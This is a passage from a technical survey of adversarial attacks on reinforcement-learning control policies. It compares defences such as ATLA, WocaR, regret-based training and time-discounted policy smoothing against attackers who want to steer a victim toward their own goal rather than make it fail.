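One can also argue that if an attack does harm without lowering the victim's reward, the reward function omits something the defender cares about. Adding the missing term would make the attack lower the reward, so zero-sum training would apply again.

Liu and colleagues show how large the omission can be. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that obeys the safety rule. Every tempting policy must break the rule, because no policy that obeys it can earn more than the best one that does. Suppose a vehicle earns reward for speed and must keep near misses below a limit. An attacker who pushes its reward above what the best rule-abiding policy earns has also pushed it over the limit. The attacker can simply maximise the vehicle's own reward, without caring about near misses. A company that monitored only reward would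 see it rise and miss the violations. Liu and colleagues also found this attack strong in practice, whereas attacks that minimised reward did not always cause violations.

Yamabe and colleagues ran a similar attack on simulated walking and running robots, as a stand-in for a car whose developers had deliberately limited its speed. The victims were only partly trained, and the attacker tried to raise their reward, so R_tgt was R itself. On one running task the reward rose from 2,178 to 4,023. The defender already has R, but a zero-sum adversary in training would have tried to lower it rather than raise it.

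The reply is right in principle. If a detour harms the company by only 5 points, there is little to defend against, and if the company would be furious about the detour, then 85 was the wrong score for that trip. Repairing the reward is harder. A penalty on every detour may teach the vehicle to sit in a traffic jam when it should go round. In the recommender, the harm may lie in the share of all recommendations that goes to one seller, which a reward that scores each recommendation separately cannot measure. Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by keeping the cost separate from the reward and giving it its own threshold.

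The more serious difficulty is that the term missing from the reward tends to be one nobody thought of. A company that did not think of detours when it listed harms would not have thought of them when it wrote the reward. Still, under both replies the defender has to know what it would mind rather than what attackers will want, and it can find that out by asking its own staff, customers and lawyers. Yamabe and colleagues' argument still holds for harms that the defender failed to foresee but would recognise on seeing them.

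### Evidence from earlier attacks

Defenders can also learn from attackers' past behaviour. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains a program to defend a computer network against a simulated intruder whose available behaviours depend on what has happened so far in the attack. Its procedure can mix two older attacker policies into the defender's training, so that the defender stays robust against behaviour it has already faced.

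An attacker with the same goal as an earlier one may try something new, so replaying the old attack is no substitute for knowing its objective. Yamabe and colleagues do not propose their attack method as a defence, but it might help defenders get closer to knowing that objective. Their attacker needs only recordings of the behaviour it wants, not a reward function. They normally used 20 recorded episodes. Four worked almost as well, but a single episode did worse. A company with logs of a few successful attacks could train an adversary to reproduce that behaviour against the next version of the policy.

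The logs would show what the attacker achieved, which may be less than it wanted, and several goals usually fit the same trips. Vehicles diverted past the shop also pass the bakery next door and avoid a rival's street, so any of these could be the goal. More seriously, defenders can use the method only after attacks have harmed someone, and it protects only against attackers who resemble earlier ones. It suits fraud and network intrusion, where the same kinds of attack recur, much better than the first release of a new vehicle.

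### Three uses of the true objective

The true R_tgt can enter a piece of research in three places, and a justification for one does not carry over to the others.

If a method meant for deployment trains on the attacker's objective, the defender needs a source for that objective that exists before release. The rules of Go qualify, as does a safety cost that the defender wrote. A benchmark's attack code does not, because a delivery company will not receive a hostile shopkeeper's reward function in advance. If the source is a guess, the results hold for attackers who match the guess.

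A researcher may also train a policy on the true objective only as an upper bound on what a defender could achieve with perfect information. This use makes no claim about deployment, so the researcher need not explain how a defender would learn the objective. Suppose the best attack sends an undefended vehicle past the shop on 70% of trips, a vehicle trained without R_tgt on 30%, and one trained with it on 20%. Training without R_tgt then lowers the attack's success rate by forty percentage points, and knowing R_tgt lowers it by ten more. Yamabe and colleagues use the true objective in a similar way for the attacker. They train a policy directly on the attacker's task and measure attacks against its reward, which they call the "target reward". Their main comparison does not include a defence trained on the attacker's true objective, so it does not show how much a defender loses by not knowing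 that objective. Such reference points also depend on how well the policy behind them was trained. In the running task above, the target reward was 3,688, and the attack exceeded it.

A test attack needs an objective. Yamabe and colleagues give some of their test attackers the exact reward function for the target task, which makes the test harder for the victim without giving the defender any information. The researcher has to justify the separation between what the test attacker knows and what the defender knows. If the team picks λ by its results against the test attack, the true objective has influenced the policy, much as the test's attack methods did in Ahmed's selection procedure.

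## Training against an attacker who wants the policy to fail

Robust training for control policies usually assumes an attacker who wants the victim to fail. The defender therefore sets the training adversary's reward to the negative of the victim's. The delivery vehicle's adversary, for example, earns 1 for every minute on the road and 1,000 for a collision, and loses 100 whenever a parcel arrives.

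The only other thing the defender needs is a limit on the attacker's power, such as the perturbation set.

### Adversaries that push

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots this way to make up for inaccurate simulators rather than to resist hostile people. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may later have to walk on ice, and nobody can list every way mass and friction will differ outside the simulator. These differences act on the robot like extra forces, as when unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the direction of motion. The training adversary therefore pushes the robot, on the foot of a one-legged hopper or on both feet of a two-legged walker, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The robot and the adversary take turns learning, because a robot trained against a fixed pattern of pushes could just learn the pattern.

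The robots coped better with changed masses and friction than ordinarily trained ones, and they earned more reward even when nothing disturbed them. They also did better when the researchers froze their policies and trained an adversary against them, a test that a recent successor, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, also uses. The zero-sum objective suits this problem well because friction has no goal for the defender to misjudge, so assuming the worst is merely cautious.

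### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the same idea to falsified observations. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses one network for the victim and another for the adversary. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the victim and run a batch of episodes. At each step, the adversary sees the true state s and proposes a change to the observation. If the changed observation falls outside B(s), the program moves it back inside. The victim acts on the result.
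2. Whenever the victim earns r, credit the adversary with −r. Update the adversary's network with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Freeze the adversary and run another batch. The victim acts on the falsified observations and keeps its own reward r. Update the victim's network.
4. Return to step 1.

With enough updates in step 2, the adversary could in principle find the most damaging attack on this particular victim. But Zhang and colleagues gave each side only one update per round in their experiments. The victim therefore changed before the adversary could find that attack, and trained against an approximation of it.

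The victim has the harder problem because it cannot see the true state. If readings can be off by up to 2 metres, a vehicle that reads 98 metres to the junction may be anywhere from 96 to 100 metres away. Remembering earlier readings can narrow this range. If the vehicle read 110 metres a moment ago and has driven 10 metres since, it must now be between 98 and 102 metres away, so the two readings together place it between 98 and 100 metres. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained victims with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

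Each victim faced hundreds of adversaries, and the worst result was recorded. An ordinarily trained policy for a simulated four-legged robot earned 5,687 without an attack and −872 under the worst one, which made the robot walk the wrong way. ATLA raised the worst result to 33, and ATLA with memory raised it to 716. Adding policy smoothing, which trains the victim to change its actions little when its observation changes little, raised it to 3,765. Smoothing without ATLA reached 2,511, so smoothing accounts for much of the gain on this robot, whose observation has 111 numbers. On two simpler robots, ATLA with memory did better than smoothing alone.

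### Cheaper searches for the worst case

An ATLA adversary has to choose a change to every number in the observation, so its search is slow when the observation contains many numbers. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a variant, PA-ATLA, whose adversary chooses a target action for the victim. A gradient step through the victim's network then changes the observation to push the victim towards that action. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the adversary chooses 6 numbers instead of 17. The gradient step requires white-box access, which the defender has during training. The adversary still picks each action to lower the victim's reward, so this is not a behaviour-targeted attack.

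In the same work, victims adapted to the kind of attacker they trained with. ATLA victims did better than PA-ATLA victims against ATLA's attack, while PA-ATLA victims did better against PA-ATLA's attack, by a much wider margin. Both attacks pursue the same objective, so knowing the objective does not protect a defender whose training adversary searches for attacks differently from the real attacker.

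In 2022, Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, removed the trained adversary altogether. Their method, WocaR, works with the set A(s) of all actions that some observation in B(s) would make the victim take. It estimates the worst-case value of an action as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of [ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

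For example, a true reading at the next junction might send the vehicle straight on, which is worth 90 from there, while some false reading in the set would make it turn left, which is worth 40, so the formula uses 40. WocaR then trains the victim to prefer actions with high worst-case and ordinary values, and smooths the policy most in states where a wrong action loses the most value. Calculating A(s) exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the method computes outer bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds may include actions that no false reading could cause, which makes the estimate cautious.

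WocaR assumes the same attacker as ATLA, one who minimizes the victim's own reward, but it calculates the worst case instead of training an attacker to find it by trial and error. Liang and colleagues reported 20% more worst-case reward than PA-ATLA on a walking robot, with about half the training data and half the running time.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) retested all three methods with 2,328 learned attackers per victim, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. Every attacker tried to minimise the victim's reward, which is exactly the objective the victims were trained against. The table gives the victim's reward under the most damaging attacker, and the training time on HalfCheetah as a multiple of ordinary training time.

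| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR | −89 | 596 | 185 | 2.1 |
| Policy smoothing | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 1.9 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.4 |

WocaR was still faster than PA-ATLA but no longer more robust. Smoothing, which doesn't train an adversary, beat all three methods on two of the three robots, even though the attackers had the objective those methods are designed to defend against.

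Andam and colleagues propose Advis, which takes episodes recorded during ordinary training and estimates what the victim would have earned if an attacker had shifted its action probabilities. Advis had the best worst-case results, but without an attack it earned only 4,627 on Walker, against 6,403 for WocaR. The comparison also puts the older methods at some disadvantage. Andam and colleagues ran each one separately with a small network, so their ATLA victims had neither the memory nor the smoothing that gave Zhang and colleagues their best results. Still, the low scores show that training with the right objective can miss a lot of possible damage when the search for attacks is weak.

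### How strong the adversary should be

A stronger training adversary does not always produce a stronger victim. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* warned that an adversary with too much force can always stop the robot, and that very large forces make learning unstable. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compared three training schedules for wind-farm controllers. Under self-play, the adversary appeared to end up dominating the controller. Of the three schedules, self-play also produced the adversary that did the most damage to a separate expert controller.

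*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right attack strength depends on where the agent is, so no fixed strength suits every situation. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. If there is no other way across and the adversary can wipe out the agent's observations on the bridge, no policy will succeed and the agent has nothing to learn from. If there is a wider bridge nearby, a strong attack on the narrow one is useful because it teaches the agent to take the safer route.

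Their solution permits only attacks that leave enough reward obtainable. For every state and action, the defender compares the best reward obtainable without an attack with the best obtainable under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still recover at least a fraction α of the difference. If a vehicle could earn 90 without an attack and 10 under the strongest one, setting α to 0.7 permits only attacks under which some policy could still earn at least 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 66.

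Checking this exactly would mean solving a new learning problem for every attack. In practice, Schott and colleagues use a slightly older copy of the victim in place of the best possible policy, and train a network to predict that copy's reward under attacks of different sizes. They test 40 sizes and use the largest that satisfies the condition to set the range from which they draw the size of the actual attack. They use a gradient to choose the attack's direction.

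The value of α also determines how readily the victim gives up reward for safety. As a rough rule, the victim switches to a safer route only if the gain in worst-case reward is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary reward. With α at 0.7, a route that earns 5 less without an attack has to earn about 12 more under the strongest attack. With α at 0.3, a gain of just over 2 is enough.

On HalfCheetah, values between about 0.5 and 0.8 gave the most robust agents under attacks of moderate size, and 0.7 did best across the whole range of sizes. These agents kept their ordinary performance, while training with large fixed attacks ruined it. The evidence comes from one robot, and the test used the same gradient method as the training. Weakening the adversary also means that the victim never trains against the strongest attacks, so it has no worst-case guarantee against them.

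### What the guarantees prove

The theory behind ATLA and WocaR describes the worst attack on a victim whose policy is fixed. It does not show that training both sides leads to the most robust policy, and a children's game illustrates why such training may not. Each player shows a coin, and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim always shows heads, the adversary learns to show tails. The victim then switches to tails, the adversary switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. The victim's safest policy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, but a sequence of best replies never reaches that policy.

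Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, address this for two-player contests by searching for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. PATROL trains several policies for each player and repeatedly updates each one against the strongest opponent currently in the collection. According to their theorem, the training converges to a pair (π₁, π₂) for which

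V(π₁, π₂) ≤ V(π₁, any opponent) + ε

where V is the first player's expected reward and ε is an error that shrinks as the training data grow. No opponent can therefore push the first player more than ε below what it earns against π₂.

The policy may earn little against π₂. In the contest between a runner and a blocker, one side's PATROL policy won only 24% of games against its trained opponent, so even a perfect guarantee would set that side's minimum winning rate no higher than 24%. Guo and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee any particular winning rate. Their theorem also requires a smooth value function and a limit on the learning rate, and it covers only games in which both players move at once, which excludes Go and poker.

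Guo and colleagues assume that the defender knows nothing in advance about the attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, describes PATROL as requiring the defender to know the attacker's agent beforehand. The defender does have to know the game, including who the other player is and which actions it can take, so the guarantee does not cover an attack by additional players.

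In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) stop the cycling by letting the adversary learn much faster than the victim, and they prove that training then reaches a near-optimal worst-case reward within a stated time. In one version, the adversary fully solves its problem before each small update of the victim. In the other, both update together, but the adversary takes far larger steps. To bring the victim's worst-case reward within δ of the best possible, this second version makes the adversary's step size proportional to δ⁴ and the victim's to δ⁸. For δ = 0.1, the adversary's steps are 10,000 times larger, ignoring constants.

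The theorem covers the average over all the victims that appear during training, so the defender deploys one drawn at random from the training history. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with 1/δ and with the number of states and actions. The proof requires a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which a neural network does not do. It also requires the starting situations to adequately cover the states that matter later.

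The defender in this model has to know more about the attack than PATROL's defender does. The attacker takes over another agent near the victim, perhaps a car in the next lane, but controls it at each step only with a fixed probability. Training uses both that probability and that agent's normal policy. Liu and colleagues report that robustness still improved greatly when the probability differed between training and testing. They treat the attack as zero-sum even if the two agents normally cooperate, because they assume that whoever takes control wants the victim to fail.

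Like all zero-sum guarantees, both theorems bound how much the victim can lose to any opponent within the model, but they do not bound how much the attacker can gain.

McMahan and colleagues let the attacker have any reward function g and prove that the difficulty of computing a defence depends on the type of attack. If the attacker can falsify observations, computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all problems. If the attacker cannot falsify observations and the victim sees the true state, an optimal defence against a zero-sum attacker can be computed efficiently. The same is true for any g if episodes have a fixed maximum length.

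The algorithm for a general g works backwards from the last step. For each action the vehicle could take at that step, the defender finds the interference that would give the attacker the highest g, then picks the action that leaves the vehicle best off after that interference. The defender repeats this for each earlier step, counting later results as part of the reward. The defender needs g at every step, along with a full model of the environment and a list of the interference the attacker can carry out.

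McMahan and colleagues criticise earlier defences for unrealistically assuming that the victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm. Their own defence needs less information, since it covers every algorithm that maximises a given attacker reward function g. But the delivery company does not know the shopkeeper's reward function either, and the optimality result does not apply if the attacker maximises a different function. Only the zero-sum version works without this information.

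### A detour that zero-sum training allows

A small example shows what the zero-sum version can leave out. The vehicle gets a reward of 1 for a delivery, 0.9 for a delivery with a detour past the shop, and 0 for a crash. The company has two policies, and both earn 1 when nobody interferes.

Policy P1 navigates by satellite and checks several sensors before it moves. A false position can send it past the shop on every trip, but no false reading in the perturbation set can make it crash. Its worst reward is 0.9. Policy P2 navigates by street signs, and no reading in the set can divert it. But it relies on a single distance sensor to brake, and the most damaging attack makes it crash with probability 0.2. Its worst expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

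| | Worst expected reward | Trips the shopkeeper can divert |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 100% |
| P2 | 0.8 | none |

Zero-sum training selects P1 because its worst-case reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the other policy. That is the right choice against an attacker who wants crashes. But if the attacker is the shopkeeper, the company has picked a policy that the shopkeeper controls completely and rejected one that gives the shopkeeper nothing. A better search would not help, because P1 would still have the higher worst-case reward with a perfect ATLA adversary, an exact WocaR calculation or a true equilibrium.

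The defender may choose the same policy even if it knows the shopkeeper's objective. In McMahan and colleagues' general defence, the defender uses g to predict the attack but still ranks policies by the victim's reward. Against P1, the shopkeeper chooses the detour, which leaves the vehicle 0.9. Against P2, every attack is equally useless to the shopkeeper. The defender breaks the tie by assuming the attack that hurts the victim most, which leaves 0.8, so it selects P1 again. If it assumed instead that a shopkeeper with nothing to gain would leave the vehicle alone, P2 would earn 1 and the defender would select it.

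The fully informed objective J_def from the previous section does select P2, because it counts the attacker's gain directly. With R_tgt equal to 1 for each trip past the shop, P1 scores −1 + λ × (1 − 0) and P2 scores −1 + λ × (0 − 0). Lower scores are better, so P2 is better for every λ above 0. P2 is still risky for the company, because an attacker who wants collisions can cause one on every fifth trip.

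## Training without assuming any objective

The shopkeeper example is invented, but Yamabe and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on trained policies. Their experiment, which included the window-opening robot arm described earlier, used five pairs of opposite tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each victim policy learned one task of a pair, and the attacker tried to make it perform the other by shifting each number in its observation by up to 0.3.

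They ran six attacks against every victim, for 50 episodes each, and reported the most successful. One attack adds random noise, and another uses gradients to choose each false observation separately. Two learn to maximise the exact reward for the attacker's task, and two learn from recordings of that task. The table gives the attack reward, so lower numbers mean a better defence. Each row is named after the attacker's task. In the window-close row, for example, the victim had learned to open the window.

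| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Regret-based | WocaR | Uniform smoothing | Time-discounted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| window-open | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| drawer-close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| drawer-open | 1,556 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
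| faucet-close | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| faucet-open | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| handle-press-side | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 1,928 or 4,067 |
| handle-pull-side | 4,268 | 532 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| door-lock | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 478 | 487 |
| door-unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |

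ATLA trains the victim against an adversary that minimises the victim's reward. Compared with no defence, it lowers the attack reward on six of the ten tasks and raises it on four. The attack reward falls from 4,268 to 532 on handle-pull-side but rises from 3,031 to 4,383 on faucet-open, and ATLA hardly helps on window-close. Zero-sum training can therefore protect against an attacker with another goal, but a defender who doesn't know the goal cannot tell in advance whether it will.

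Uniform smoothing beats ATLA on all ten tasks without using the attacker's objective or training an adversary. Some attack rewards against it look high because the attacker's task gives some reward even for behaviour the attacker did not cause. On faucet-close, random noise alone yields an attack reward of 1,253 against the uniformly smoothed victim, so the best attack adds only about 300.

A few cells are uncertain. For time-discounted smoothing on handle-press-side, the paper's summary gives 1,928, but its full results include an attack that reached 4,067. If the second number is right, the defence largely failed on that task. Other mismatches are small, such as 4,378 instead of 4,270 for ATLA on window-close. The reported spreads measure variation between test episodes, not between repeated trainings of the same kind of victim.

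### Why smoothing needs no objective

By keeping the victim's actions steady across the perturbation set, policy smoothing limits what any attacker can gain. The proof takes three steps.

Start with how the victim spends its time. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, where step t counts with weight (1 − γ)γ^t. These weights add up to 1. The attacker's average reward per step is then

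g(π) = the sum, over all s and a, of ρ_π(s, a) × R_tgt(s, a)

This is the normalised return, which equals (1 − γ) times the discounted total G(π) used earlier. An attack changes the shares but leaves the reward function alone. If R_tgt always lies between −R̄ and R̄, then

g(π∘ν) − g(π) ≤ R̄ × the sum, over all s and a, of |ρ_π∘ν(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)|

The right-hand side depends on the attacker's reward only through its maximum size. Whatever its objective, the attacker can gain only by changing where the victim goes and what the victim does there.

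Yamabe and colleagues state the assumption as an upper bound on R_tgt, but this step needs a bound on its absolute value. If the shopkeeper's reward is 0 when the vehicle passes the shop and −1 otherwise, its upper bound is 0, and putting R̄ = 0 into the formula would wrongly imply that no attack can gain anything. The formula is correct with R̄ = 1, which bounds the absolute value.

The second step replaces the difference in shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives

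g(π∘ν) − g(π) ≤ R̄ × √(2D)

where D is the KL divergence of ρ_π∘ν from ρ_π.

The third step relates D to the victim's individual decisions. Let k_t be the divergence between the victim's normal action probabilities and those under attack, averaged over the states that the unattacked victim visits at step t. The probability of a trip is the product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the probabilities of each move to a new state. An attack on observations changes only the action probabilities, so the other factors cancel when we compare a trip's probability with and without the attack. The divergence between trips through step t is therefore k₀ + k₁ + … + k_t.

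Looking only at the last state and action of a trip cannot increase this divergence, and neither can averaging over t. Each k_t counts towards step t and every later step, whose weights add up to γ^t. Therefore

D ≤ k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + …

and the attacker's gain is at most R̄ × √(2 × that sum). The defender can estimate the sum from ordinary training trips, because it averages over states visited without an attack.

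The cancellation works only if the attacker does not change the environment's physics, so the bound applies to a shopkeeper who falsifies position readings but not to one who blocks the road.

### A numerical example

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the divergence is 0.001 at every step. A vehicle that normally turns left half the time would turn left just over 52% of the time under attack. The discounted sum is 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01, so the normalised return can rise by at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141 times the maximum reward R̄.

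Yamabe and colleagues prove a looser limit. Their theorem multiplies the discounted sum by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, a factor the argument above doesn't need. This raises the limit from 0.141 to 0.447. The proof in their appendix ends with 1/(1 − γ²) instead, about 5.3, which gives 0.324. They also state the theorem for the ordinary discounted total, but their proof uses the normalised return. Dividing by 1 − γ converts the normalised return back to the total, so the limit of 0.141 becomes a gain of 1.41 R̄, out of a largest possible total of 10 R̄.

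Early decisions matter most in this sum because an early error affects every later step. If the defender removes all divergence from the first ten steps, the limit falls from 0.141 to 0.084. Removing it from the next ten instead lowers the limit only to 0.124.

This emphasis on early steps relies on an assumption about the attacker, because the bound discounts the attacker's reward with the same γ as the victim's. With γ at 0.9, all the steps from 50 onwards together carry about half a percent of the weight. A shopkeeper who only cares where the vehicle is at the end of a long trip could therefore succeed completely while barely changing g. The bound holds for any R_tgt, but it is informative only if the attacker discounts later rewards at roughly the rate set by γ.

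### Two ways to smooth a policy

Uniform smoothing in the table is SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. SA-PPO subtracts a penalty from what PPO maximises:

λ × the sum, over sampled states s, of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of the divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) ]

The defender can treat each state separately instead of planning an attack over a whole trip. An attacker who mixes several false observations cannot cause more divergence than the worst of them would alone.

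An ordinary gradient search that starts at the true observation cannot find that worst observation, because the divergence is smallest there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or calculate an upper bound on the divergence over the whole perturbation set. At each sampled state, the bound is at least as large as the worst-case divergence and may be larger.

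They justified the penalty with a theorem about the victim's own reward. The loss under the worst attack is at most a constant α times the largest change in action probabilities in any state. The theorem holds for any policy and any bounded reward function, so the defender can replace the victim's reward with −R_tgt. A loss of −R_tgt is a gain for the attacker, so the theorem then bounds the attacker's gain, and α depends only on the reward's maximum size. Yamabe and colleagues describe such guarantees as limited to reward-minimising attacks, but this one also applies to attackers with other goals.

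Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) say in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the original α was wrong. They also replace the largest change with an average over the states the victim visits. Their corrected bound allows a normalised gain of 0.447 in the example above. Although they wrote the average for the victim's own reward, it also gives early steps more weight. The emphasis on early steps therefore comes from discounting and is not specific to behaviour-targeted attacks, as Yamabe and colleagues suggest.

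Time-discounted robust training, Yamabe and colleagues' method, multiplies the penalty at step t by γ^t and otherwise follows SA-PPO. Training took 4.5 hours on window-close, compared with 3.8 for uniform smoothing, 7.8 for ATLA and 2.2 for ordinary PPO.

They also tested it on simulated walking and running robots against two attackers with opposite goals. One tried to raise the victim's reward, as with the speed-limited car mentioned earlier. On HalfCheetah, its best attack nearly doubled an undefended victim's reward, but raised a smoothed victim's only from 1,970 to 2,606. The other tried to make fully trained victims do badly. It cut an undefended victim's reward to 160, while the time-discounted victim kept 2,981 and the uniformly smoothed one 2,826. The researchers trained separate victims for the two experiments, but the penalty didn't include either attacker's goal.

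### The costs

Smoothing penalises every change in behaviour, including changes the victim needs. A vehicle may have to brake if it reads 98 metres to a junction but should not brake if it reads 102 metres. If both readings belong to the same perturbation set, the penalty discourages the vehicle from responding to them differently. With a large enough λ, the policy with the lowest loss ignores its observations altogether, so no attacker can control it, but it is useless in traffic.

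The effect of smoothing on clean reward varies a lot by task. On a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing raised clean reward from 5,271 to 6,624. In Meta-World, smoothing usually lowered it. Averaged over Yamabe and colleagues' ten tasks, clean reward was 4,545 for undefended victims, 4,543 for ATLA, 4,244 for time-discounted smoothing and 3,510 for uniform smoothing. On door-lock, even the time-discounted victim lost about 41% of its clean reward.

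Compared with uniform smoothing, time-discounting raises clean reward by an average of 28.2%. Gains of 96.5% on drawer-close and 82.5% on door-unlock account for nearly two thirds of that average.

Time-discounting's gain on the drawer-close task came with no protection against the attack. The time-discounted victim earned 4,237 on its own task, but the attacker earned 4,860, slightly more than against an undefended victim. Uniform smoothing stopped the attack almost completely, holding the attacker's reward to 4, but it reduced the victim's clean reward to 2,156, less than half of the undefended victim's 4,714. Excluding drawer-close, the average improvement from time-discounting is 20.6%.

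Yamabe and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.03 and 0.5 on drawer-close, and none gave both robustness and good clean reward. Under time-discounting, the attack reward stayed above 4,500 at every value. Under uniform smoothing, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the attack reward from 4,809 to 5, but it also reduced clean reward from 4,129 to 2,183.

One possible explanation is that the attacker takes control late, when the discounted penalty has almost disappeared. With γ at 0.99, for example, the penalty at step 300 is only 5% of its initial strength. But weak uniform smoothing also failed, so the task may need more smoothing throughout than the victim can tolerate.

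The comparison also favours time-discounting somewhat, because it uses λ = 0.3 for both methods, and the same λ gives a weaker total penalty when later steps count for less. On drawer-open, lowering the uniform method's λ to 0.2 raised its clean reward from 4,161 to 4,766, close to the time-discounted victim's 4,802. But the uniform victim's attack reward also rose from 403 to 670, compared with 378 for time-discounting, so time-discounting still offered the better trade-off on that task.

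The defender must still guess the perturbation set, and if the guessed set is too large, the penalty treats more pairs of different situations as if they were alike. Even if the guess is right, training covers only a sample of states, and Yamabe and colleagues say their method offers no certified guarantee.

### What knowing the objective would add

Yamabe and colleagues' main comparison and appendices cover the same defences, none of which is trained on the reward R_tgt. Two of the test attacks already learn from it, so a researcher could put such an attacker into ATLA's training loop and measure how much protection the extra knowledge adds.

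Drawer-close would be the most informative task for this comparison. If a victim trained with R_tgt kept most of its clean reward and still resisted the attack, the tradeoff between the two under uniform smoothing would come largely from not knowing what to prevent. If the informed victim faced the same tradeoff, the cause would be the task or the size of the perturbation set. On handle-pull-side, smoothing already holds the attacker to 10 or less, so knowing the objective could hardly improve robustness.

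### Methods that drop only the attacker's strategy

Several other defences train without an adversary, and the papers introducing them describe them as independent of any particular attacker. But a defence can cover every strategy an attacker might use to choose false observations and still assume what the attacker wants. WocaR, for example, calculates the worst case for the victim's own reward, which assumes that the attacker wants to minimise that reward.

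Regret-based training also assumes no objective for the attacker. In *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) look for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst possible attacker. Regret here is the gap between the policy's unattacked and attacked reward.

Searching over all attackers is impractical, so the main approximation adds up a simpler quantity, the regret at each step. Suppose the vehicle reads a gap of 3 metres and overtakes. If the reading is right, it earns 1, but if the true gap is the smallest the perturbation set allows, it earns −10. The regret for that step is the difference, 11. Staying in lane might earn 0.8 if the reading is right and 0.7 at worst, for a regret of 0.1. The victim learns to prefer actions whose reward depends little on which nearby state is the true one.

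This calculation uses no attacker's strategy, but it does use the victim's reward. In the earlier example, the shopkeeper can always divert P1, while P2 can crash but cannot be diverted. P1 loses at most 0.1 under attack and P2 loses 0.2, so minimizing regret selects P1, as zero-sum training does.

In a small motorway test, Belaire and colleagues counted how often an attack changed the victim's chosen action. Attacks on RADIAL, a method that penalises training losses under false observations, changed the action 5% of the time, but the score fell from over 22 to 4.16. The team's best regret-based version, which also trains against generated attackers, still scored 20.1 although attacks changed its action 60% of the time. That is a good result against an attacker who wants a crash, but it would also suit a shopkeeper who wants a quiet detour, because the attacker can often change the victim's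 action without lowering its score much.

The Meta-World results fit this. Regret-based training lowered the attack reward on door-lock from 2,043 to 712, but on faucet-open the attacker got 4,254, more than it got against an undefended policy. Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own implementation because they found no public code, so the original implementation might perform differently.

A later method accounts for the victim's uncertainty about its true state. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) defines the adversarial counterfactual error as the difference between the victim's expected reward if its observation is correct and its expected reward given a belief about the true state. Training maximises ordinary reward while keeping an accumulated version of this error low.

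The simpler way to compute the belief gives each nearby state a weight of e raised to the divergence between the victim's actions there and its actions at the observation. Two candidates with divergences of 2 and 0 would get 88% and 12% of the belief. This assumes that an attacker would rather hide a state in which the victim would have acted very differently. A more elaborate version also accounts for whether a simulated gradient attack from each candidate state would have found a more disruptive false observation.

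This method therefore assumes more about the attacker than regret-based training does. It measures error in the victim's reward, and it also forms its belief by assuming that the attacker wants the largest possible change in action. The shopkeeper wants one particular turn, and a false reading that changes the action only slightly may be enough to cause it. Against that attacker, the method could assign the 88% to the wrong state.

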